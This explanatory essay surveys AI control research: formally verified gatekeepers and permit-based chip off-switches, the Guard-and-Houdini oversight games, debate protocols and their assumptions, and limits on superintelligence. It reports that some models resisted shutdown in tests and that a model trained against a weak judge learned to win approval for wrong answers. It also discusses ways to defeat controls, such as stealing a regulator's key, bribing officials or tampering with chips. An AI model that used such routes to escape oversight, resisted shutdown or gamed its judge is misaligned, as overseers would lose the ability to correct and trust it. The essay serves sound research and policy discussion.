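The third step is hard because the AI has to turn what it learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro thought that large neural networks were too messy to verify. They argued that networks are special for how they learn rather than how they run, so a conventional program that replaces a trained network need not be slower. The AI could write the program itself, or a second AI could derive it by examining the network. They conceded that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have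 to be an AGI, and that by then it might be too late. The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader version of the idea. Its 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper argues that testing alone can't guarantee safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

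The checker for the chemical tank couldn't show that the pressure actually stayed below 90, because a nearby fire might heat the gas. To prove something about outcomes, people need three things:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it would cover the valve, the heat and the leaks.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the chance of the pressure passing 90 in any year be less than one in a million.
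- A verifier produces a proof, or some other guarantee with a number attached, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The probability should also allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps, it should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely accurate models. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%.

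A model can be right without being exact. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, explains this in a reply to critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. If every temperature below 50 is safe, nobody needs to know the exact one.

Vague models are easier to trust, but less can be proved with them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model needn't predict what people will do, as long as it allows for a range of behaviour. If that range includes stepping off the kerb at any moment, a car may have to stay parked for anyone to prove that it can't hit a pedestrian. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper began but doesn't accept its main claims, objected under Ammann's reply that it is "risible" to expect models that are both safely vague and precise enough to be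 useful. That seems too sweeping for aircraft controllers, which engineers already model and verify, but it is a serious objection for systems that constantly deal with people.

In the same discussion, Omohundro agreed that directly verifying networks like today's language models probably isn't practical. He emphasized a "gatekeeper" instead. The network can perform any computation, but the gatekeeper allows an action it proposes only if the network submits a valid proof with it.

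### A chip that runs only with a permit

Tegmark and Omohundro describe an off-switch for AI that doesn't require anyone to reach the machine. Chips would stop running unless they kept receiving digital permits, an idea the two first heard from Anthony Aguirre.

In a simple version, a regulator holds a secret key, a long number that it uses to sign permits. Every chip contains a matching public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to produce one. A permit might allow chip 4127 to run from noon until one o'clock. The chip checks the serial number, the time and the signature, and switches on its processor only if all three are right. To keep running after one o'clock, it needs a new permit.

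A proof can establish that no message will start the processor without passing all three checks. That would rule out a class of programming errors that attackers often exploit. But the off-switch also depends on several assumptions that the proof doesn't cover.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The regulator's key stays secret. | Somebody steals it, or an AI bribes or deceives an official who can use it. |
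| Nobody can forge a signature without the key. | Somebody discovers a fast way to do so. |
| The chip matches the design in the proof. | A factory adds a hidden circuit. |
| Nobody tampers with the chip. | An attacker replaces the public key or turns back the clock. |
| The AI needs chips of this kind. | It runs on older chips that require no permit. |

The first assumption can fail in embarrassing ways. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. Even a valid proof that the lock opened only with the right code would have been almost worthless, because the code was so easy to guess.

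The second is a mathematical assumption that nobody has proved. The security of ordinary digital signatures depends on the belief that certain calculations take too long, and in October 2026 AI overturned a widely accepted belief about another hard calculation.

For the third and fourth, Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. They would also like chips that are easy to inspect, because researchers have shown how to hide a component that gains a little charge each time the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually lets an attacker in. Sensors that disable a chip create a new weakness, since an attacker could set them off to shut down a hospital's computers.

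Even if every assumption holds, the permit controls only when the chip runs, not what an AI does during the hour the permit covers. The regulator also has to notice a problem before it can withhold the next permit. Still, this is safer than a chip that runs until somebody turns it off, because the chip stops if nobody acts.

### From the proof to the world

Ammann considers Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) one of the two most substantial critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing computer. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of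 the risk to software. If proofs had removed all of the software risk, about 40% of missions would still have failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. The first two replies are fair, although making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. The third doesn't account for Yampolskiy's point that attackers have an easier job because they need an accurate model only of the part of the world that their plan uses. They may also keep that model to themselves.

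*On Controllability of AI* quotes an earlier objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on today's physics might no longer hold when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues are less worried about this. They say that current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Gaps in biology and psychology are a bigger problem. As they point out, no one could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells, even with perfect physics.

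Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Checking every wire might mean taking the machine apart, and somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through their hardware. They propose building large systems from small components, each with its own proof and protection against tampering. This would reduce the problem, but people would still have to make and inspect the components.

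Some of the disagreement is about how much safety the proposal would guarantee. Dickson thought its supporters wanted failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper requires only a known limit on the risk. That's true, but Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that people who want to be "sure" that their AGI never escapes should run only versions that provably can't.

### A definition of harm, or a list

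A proof that an AI will not harm anyone requires a formal definition of harm, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Designers could use a simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints without reducing harm. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, if they had a reliable way to read its beliefs.

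Machines that make DNA to order raise the same problem in a more dangerous form. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said such a proof would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

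Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences and a gatekeeper would make sure the machine produced nothing else. Nobody, he said, was proposing to calculate which DNA is safe. This is a much better idea, because checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify and verify. But it is more modest than what he and Tegmark imagined in 2023, which was AI that would make no biological design unless it was "provably safe for humans". With a list, the board decides what is safe, and it can make mistakes. The machine also can't make a new medicine until the board has approved its sequence, and new medicines are one of the main reasons people want such AI.

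Tegmark and Omohundro deliberately began with requirements that are easy to state, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password. Proofs that systems meet such requirements would protect people from many attacks by an AI, but not from one that persuades an employee to type in the password.

### AI that writes proofs

In 2023 the main technical obstacle seemed to be the labour of writing proofs. People had verified seL4, a small core for an operating system, with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". The best AI they knew of could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, all of which people had already proved. They predicted that AI would soon do much better.

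In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), OpenAI's AI produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026. By the next day the company also had a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs whose checker verifies every step. OpenAI published both proofs.

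In an earlier release, on 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of results from an unreleased model. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of them, repeats the company's warning that results without a Lean version "could have issues". The same AI wrote all the papers, but readers can rely on those with a Lean proof without trusting the AI, because Lean checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the same kind of assurance about safety.

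This progress seriously weakens the objection that proofs about complicated software will always take too much work. It does much less to answer Dickson, who already expected AI to help with proofs and thought that modelling the world and specifying what people want would be harder. People don't agree on what it means to harm somebody, whereas mathematicians had agreed for 35 years on what the local smoothing conjecture says.

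Even in mathematics, people have to read the statement that the computer checked. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's October proofs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a clear example from December, a release of six papers about spaces that have the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. An expert can quickly spot the difference between "one" and "infinitely many", but a gap in a thousand-page specification for a power grid would be much easier to miss.

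### Britain's attempt to build it

The largest test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, directed the programme at the start. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would persuade others to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers.

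The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop AI that specialised in this kind of work, but in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that it had moved £18 million from developing the specialised AI to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

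ARIA now wants to start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured first project was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An earlier American military programme provided good evidence that this can work. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But the testers were trying to break into ordinary machines, and nobody has yet shown that a similar proof can restrain a highly capable AI.

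Hatfield-Dodds called the wider agenda "vaporware" in early 2025 and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair so soon after the papers came out. In May 2026, Ammann still described convincing demonstrations as a goal for the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dickson had asked how an outsider can tell that a proof is about this system and not another, and Ammann also listed that question as unsolved.

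Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. ARIA is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also wants better ways for the people affected to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question no proof can settle.

Proofs also protect people only where someone requires them. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the law to make every supplier of powerful hardware block programs that lack a proof, much as drug regulators keep untested medicines off the market. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verified tools can't compete with generally capable AI, which was also Vinge's argument against safety rules. Omohundro also worries that even small models running on phones, which a rule for data centres would not cover, may become capable enough to do harm.

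## 2025: Measuring whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems

The leading AI systems come without proofs of safety, so people have to supervise them. This is easy enough while the supervisor understands the work better than the system does. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers can study such methods with present models. In their experiments, people who worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the chatbot did alone.

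Yampolskiy's case was mostly about whether control can be certain. Anyone who would accept control that is only likely needs to know how quickly the odds fall as an AI becomes more capable than its overseer, and experiments can at least begin to answer that. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Tegmark was one of the four authors.

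### Separate ratings for guarding and escaping

The study treats oversight as a game and uses Elo scores, the rating system of chess, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. If the overseen system is D points ahead, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>).

Equal players each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%, of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1% of the time.

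Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the overseen system Houdini. Each AI model has a general rating and, in each game, separate ratings as Guard and Houdini, which can differ a lot. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

The researchers then modelled how a model's rating in a game changes as its general rating rises, using a sloping line with a plateau at each end. On the lower plateau, models are too weak to play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. On the slope, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed amount to the game rating. On the upper plateau, models play as well as the game allows.

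A shallow slope makes a large general gap less serious. If 100 general points add only 50 game points for both Guards and Houdinis, a general gap of 400 becomes a gap of 200 in the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

Engels and colleagues first tested the model on a version of Nim in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after each turn, answering a one with a four, a two with a three, and so on. Someone who knows this can't get any better at the game, and even a superintelligence would lose to them if it had to go second. It is much less clear whether real oversight has an upper plateau that people can reach.

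### Four oversight games

The main experiments used 14 language models in four games that are more like real supervision. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them. | 13.5% |
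| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden malicious change. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A defender tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping human control. | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right 50% of the time, while players who act at random in the other three games almost never win, so Debate's higher success rate doesn't necessarily make it the best of the four.

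Engels and colleagues extrapolated these figures by extending the fitted lines and assuming that no model reaches a plateau. The models' general ratings ran from 1103, for the small Llama 3.2 3B, to 1377, for the ChatGPT-4o of early 2025, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, short of 400. All 14 models are also far behind the best systems of late 2026.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) shows how this sort of extension can mislead. Canale looked at how the effort needed to limit a fault changes as models grow. If a common fault grows slowly and a rare one grows quickly, measurements on small models will mostly reflect the slow one, and the forecast for large models will be too optimistic. His first measurements were fairly encouraging. For one kind of attack on text classifiers, the computing needed to keep the attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.6th power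 of model size, so a model ten times as large needed only about four times as much. But his tests on chat-style models stopped at 72 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about leading models.

In three of the four games (Mafia, Debate and Wargames), models improved faster as Guards than as Houdinis as their general ability rose, which is somewhat encouraging for overseers. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. Houdinis gained more from general ability only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models produced more working backdoors, though these were no harder for a reviewer to find.

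The experiments may also underestimate how well a determined model could deceive. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive and would have liked to train them for it, but many were proprietary. On the other hand, the reviewer in Backdoor Code only read the program, while a company could also test it, rewrite it, or refuse to run it.

### Chains of overseers

If a 400-point gap is too large, people could try to divide it into smaller steps. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps.

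Each step in a chain of oversight must be very reliable, because one untrustworthy model could approve everything above it. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose each general point adds one game point. Let g be the total general gap, n the number of steps, and a the advantage that a Houdini has over a Guard with the same general rating. The chance that every step succeeds is then

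[1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(a + g/n)/400</sup>)]<sup>n</sup>.

For a general gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | Guard and Houdini evenly matched at equal general ability | Guard 800 points ahead at equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 87% |

So a chain helps only if guarding is easier than escaping for models of the same ability. Checking a formal proof is an extreme example of an easy job for the Guard, which is why Tegmark liked it. Where the two sides are evenly matched, adding steps makes oversight more likely to fail. Even in the favourable column, the best chain fails about one time in eight.

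The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Models with similar training may share a blind spot, so a trick that gets past one may get past them all. But the calculation also assumes that every model in the chain is trying to escape. If only one in ten were, the risk at a step with a 95% success rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and overseers would keep control through ten steps about 95% of the time. The games don't measure how many models would try to escape.

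### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the project's first test, physicists calculated whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which is the calculation Cegłowski cited. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. According to the 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses were always greater.

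In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it had turned out slightly lower. The constant is named after this figure, but nobody seems to have calculated it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. The 1946 report argues convincingly that the reaction wouldn't spread, but it gives no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000.

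Tegmark wants companies to calculate their own risk. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a May 2025 Guardian report archived by News Sniffer, gives his own estimate as 90%. That is about the failure rate in Backdoor Code and Wargames at a gap of 400 points. But the failure rate depends largely on the gap chosen, and there is no particular reason to choose 400. If guarding and escaping are evenly matched, a single overseer fails 76% of the time at a gap of 200, 91% at 400 and 99% at 800.

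The physicists could deliberately overestimate the danger. They assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than it was likely to be, and the energy losses were still greater than the gains. This put an upper limit on the risk, even though the exact risk was unknown. Nobody can set such a limit for AI, because nobody knows how good at deception a system could possibly be. The oversight games give only an estimate, which could be too high or too low.

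The exercise is still useful. Engels and colleagues mention that the AI researcher Yann LeCun put the risk close to zero, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10% to 20%. A published calculation would at least show which assumption they disagree about. Kent, writing about the safety of particle colliders, also recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. He pointed out that physicists had called a risk of one in 50 million reassuring, although with six billion people on Earth it amounts to 120 expected deaths.

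The constant describes only one attempt at control. If people repeat the attempt with each new generation of AI, the risk builds up. With a 10% chance of permanent failure each time, the chance of still having control falls to 50% in about 6.6 years at one generation a year, but in less than seven months at one a month. Waiting longer between generations therefore makes control likely to last longer, even if no single attempt becomes safer.

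The games also end quickly, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model for months. If 1,000 copies each try to escape once and an overseer catches 99% of attempts, about ten attempts will succeed. But having many copies can also help the overseer, because catching one is a reason to suspect the rest. An overseer who catches only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of catching at least one out of 20. That warning comes in time only if people can undo any escapes that came before it.

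### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

The results for Debate look discouraging beside the theory, which suggests that a weak judge can check a far more capable system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed Debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a person decides who has won, without having to be able to answer the question themselves.

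Suppose Alice says that a calculation of a million steps gives 7, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice has to state the result she gets after half a million steps. Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long.

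The judge also has to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation by a circuit of logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 23 binary digits: 20 to identify the gate, one for Alice's output and two for the gate's inputs. This assumes that Bob can always find the mistake and that the judge always checks the gate correctly.

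Real debaters can't always find the mistake in an opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so he knows that she is wrong somewhere. But finding the factors would take far too long, so he can't say where, and under the original rules he will probably dispute the wrong range and lose.

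Their solution is to let Bob answer with probabilities, such as a 10% chance that each range contains a factor. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. She can't find the factors either, so she has no good way to choose and can gain very little. As a result, a false argument no longer wins just because its flaw is hard to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice, but the proof needs several assumptions:

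- Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. Each extra part can multiply Bob's work by about eight.
- When Alice is right, she can answer every smaller question on which her argument depends.
- Her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about what the majority shows. But in an argument with 100 links that must all hold, a 1% doubt about each link could mean that one of them is always broken.
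- The human judgement at the end is correct.
- Training actually leads the debaters to good strategies.

If a correct argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though she is right, just as the cautious checker for the chemical tank rejects some safe programs. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

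In the oversight games, by contrast, ordinary models argued for three rounds with no training in debate and no rules that narrowed the dispute to something the judge could check. The poor results therefore show that letting two models argue isn't enough, but they don't refute the theory.

### Debates with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about science and technology in front of non-expert judges. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve. When the researchers combined several human judges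 by a weighted vote, debate raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. This is a problem for chains of overseers, in which AI has to do most of the judging.

People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known human bias. This rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary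 debate, though a system trained for years to win might produce a larger one.

Other experiments help to explain why the results are so mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models they tested on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two AI systems work through their disagreement together. This beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

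These studies all tested models without further training. The more important test for control is training models against a judge, because training rewards whatever the judge approves, including convincing mistakes. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and eventually its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Debate training added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

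When the critic could write as much as it liked, it soon won almost every debate, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. They think that without a restriction like this, training by debate would probably teach the models to exploit the judge. Maths is a favourable case because the researchers could check the judge's decisions against known answers. They couldn't do that for a research plan or a political judgement, where people would need the help most.

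These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production, although companies monitor their AI agents as they work.

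## 2024 to 2026: Which limits remain, and whether they would keep people in control

Overseers do worse the further a system is ahead of them, so it matters how far ahead a system could get. If AI stopped improving soon after reaching human level, the gap might stay small enough to manage. In 2026, researchers described in some detail which limits an advanced AI would face. That October, AI disproved several limits on computation that computer scientists had relied on for decades.

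### Why progress is unlikely to stop at the human level

In *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence. They reason that even if every AI system stayed as capable as an average person, people could copy it along with everything it had learned, run it faster, and let the copies share their experience.

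The number of copies depends on computing power. The DeepMind researchers estimate that each year the same money buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better methods make each unit of computing do 3 times as much. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, a company that can run one copy today could run ten billion.

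The DeepMind researchers define superintelligence as a system that would do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so about ten times faster. Whether many average systems could meet that standard together depends on the work. Copies help a great deal when a job divides into parts, but much less when each step has to wait for the one before. The researchers leave open how well large groups of AI systems would cooperate.

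They also describe co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that systems trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, no matter how many, would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, a single system might stall near the human level in science. That would do little to keep it under control, because breaking into a computer or deceiving an official requires no new concepts in physics. A million copies thinking a hundred times faster than people would also bring back Wiener's problem of machines that finish acting before anyone understands what they are doing.

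### The best possible agent

Although nobody knows how intelligent a real machine could become, there is a theory of the best agent that could exist even in principle. It starts from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the DeepMind paper's authors, proposed in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight for simpler tasks:

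score = sum over all tasks of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V.

Here V is the reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings work and what earns a reward, and starts by giving shorter hypotheses more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. If it sees a lamp go on, off, on and off, "the lamp alternates" and "the lamp alternates until noon and then stays on" both fit, but AIXI gives the first more weight because it is simpler. If the answer matters enough, it will wait until noon and look.

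Nobody can build AIXI. Its hypotheses include programs that never finish, and no computer can identify all of them because the halting problem is undecidable. *From AGI to ASI* describes programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need vastly more computing power for each modest gain.

AIXI is therefore a true ceiling on intelligence, but overseers can learn very little from it. The score averages over all computable tasks, most of which would interest nobody, while escaping human control takes a few particular skills. A machine could be excellent at those and still score far below AIXI. The score is also capped at 1 by definition, whatever an agent can do to its overseers, because no reward is above 1 and the weights add up to less than 1.

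### Chaos, waiting and intractable problems

The DeepMind researchers list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, including the speed of light, Landauer's limit and the undecidable questions of logic. Three other limits would affect its plans more directly.

Chaotic systems limit prediction. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to about one degree in 20 days, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Thermometers a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days. A superintelligence with perfect software would face the same limit, so it couldn't predict what the weather, or perhaps a stock market, will do on a given day next year. But it wouldn't always need such predictions to reach its goals, because it could respond to changes as they happened, as a sailor adjusts the sails when the wind shifts.

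Some experiments depend on slow physical processes. A grower who wants to know how well a new kind of apple tree will fruit in its tenth year has to wait ten years, unless somebody can simulate the tree precisely enough. A thousand copies of an AI could study a thousand trees at once but couldn't make any of them grow faster. This limit could help overseers by slowing plans that depend on new biology or new factories, but it wouldn't slow a plan that needs only a convincing email.

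Other problems would take too much calculation to solve exactly. Even a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, but chess programs already beat every human player by using good approximations. The DeepMind researchers therefore think that theoretical limits reveal little about what a superintelligence could do. Limits on how well a problem can be approximated would be more informative, but they note that much less is known about these.

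The philosopher Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), does think that a limit on calculation protects people. He addresses the fear that a superintelligence with some arbitrary goal would seek power to achieve it. To pursue such a goal perfectly, it would have to weigh the effects of its actions on a huge number of interacting things. The combinations multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Heylighen argues that a real intelligence therefore has to rely on values to decide what is relevant, and that language models absorb human values from human writing. He also argues that these models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate because, unlike animals, they didn't evolve by having to keep themselves alive.

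The frame problem shows that no machine can calculate the best action, but a dangerous machine would need only a good enough one. A chess program pursues checkmate effectively without examining every line of play or sharing any human value except winning. A machine could also learn from human writing what is relevant to people without caring about it. Heylighen's point about drives is more persuasive for a model that only answers questions than for one trained to complete long tasks. Some models trained for long tasks have resisted shutdown in tests.

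### How fast capability could grow

Good's intelligence explosion suggests that growth might be too fast for anyone to react. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worked out what the most extreme kind of growth would require. Let A be some measure of an AI system's capability, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A).

Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> gives the time needed to reach infinity:

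T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to ∞.

If the total is finite and f stays positive as A grows, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The table compares three growth rules for a system that starts at A = 2.

| Growth rule f(A) | A at time 1 | A at time 2 | A at time 3 | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 14.8 | 40 | No |
| A log A | 6.6 | 168 | 1.1 million | No |
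| A<sup>2</sup> | – | – | – | Yes, at time 0.5 |

The first rule gives ordinary exponential growth. The middle rule gives faster growth but no singularity, because its integral grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. Economists usually assume that f(A) is some power of A, and under that assumption any growth faster than exponential does lead to a singularity. Ord suggests that the middle rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to log A.

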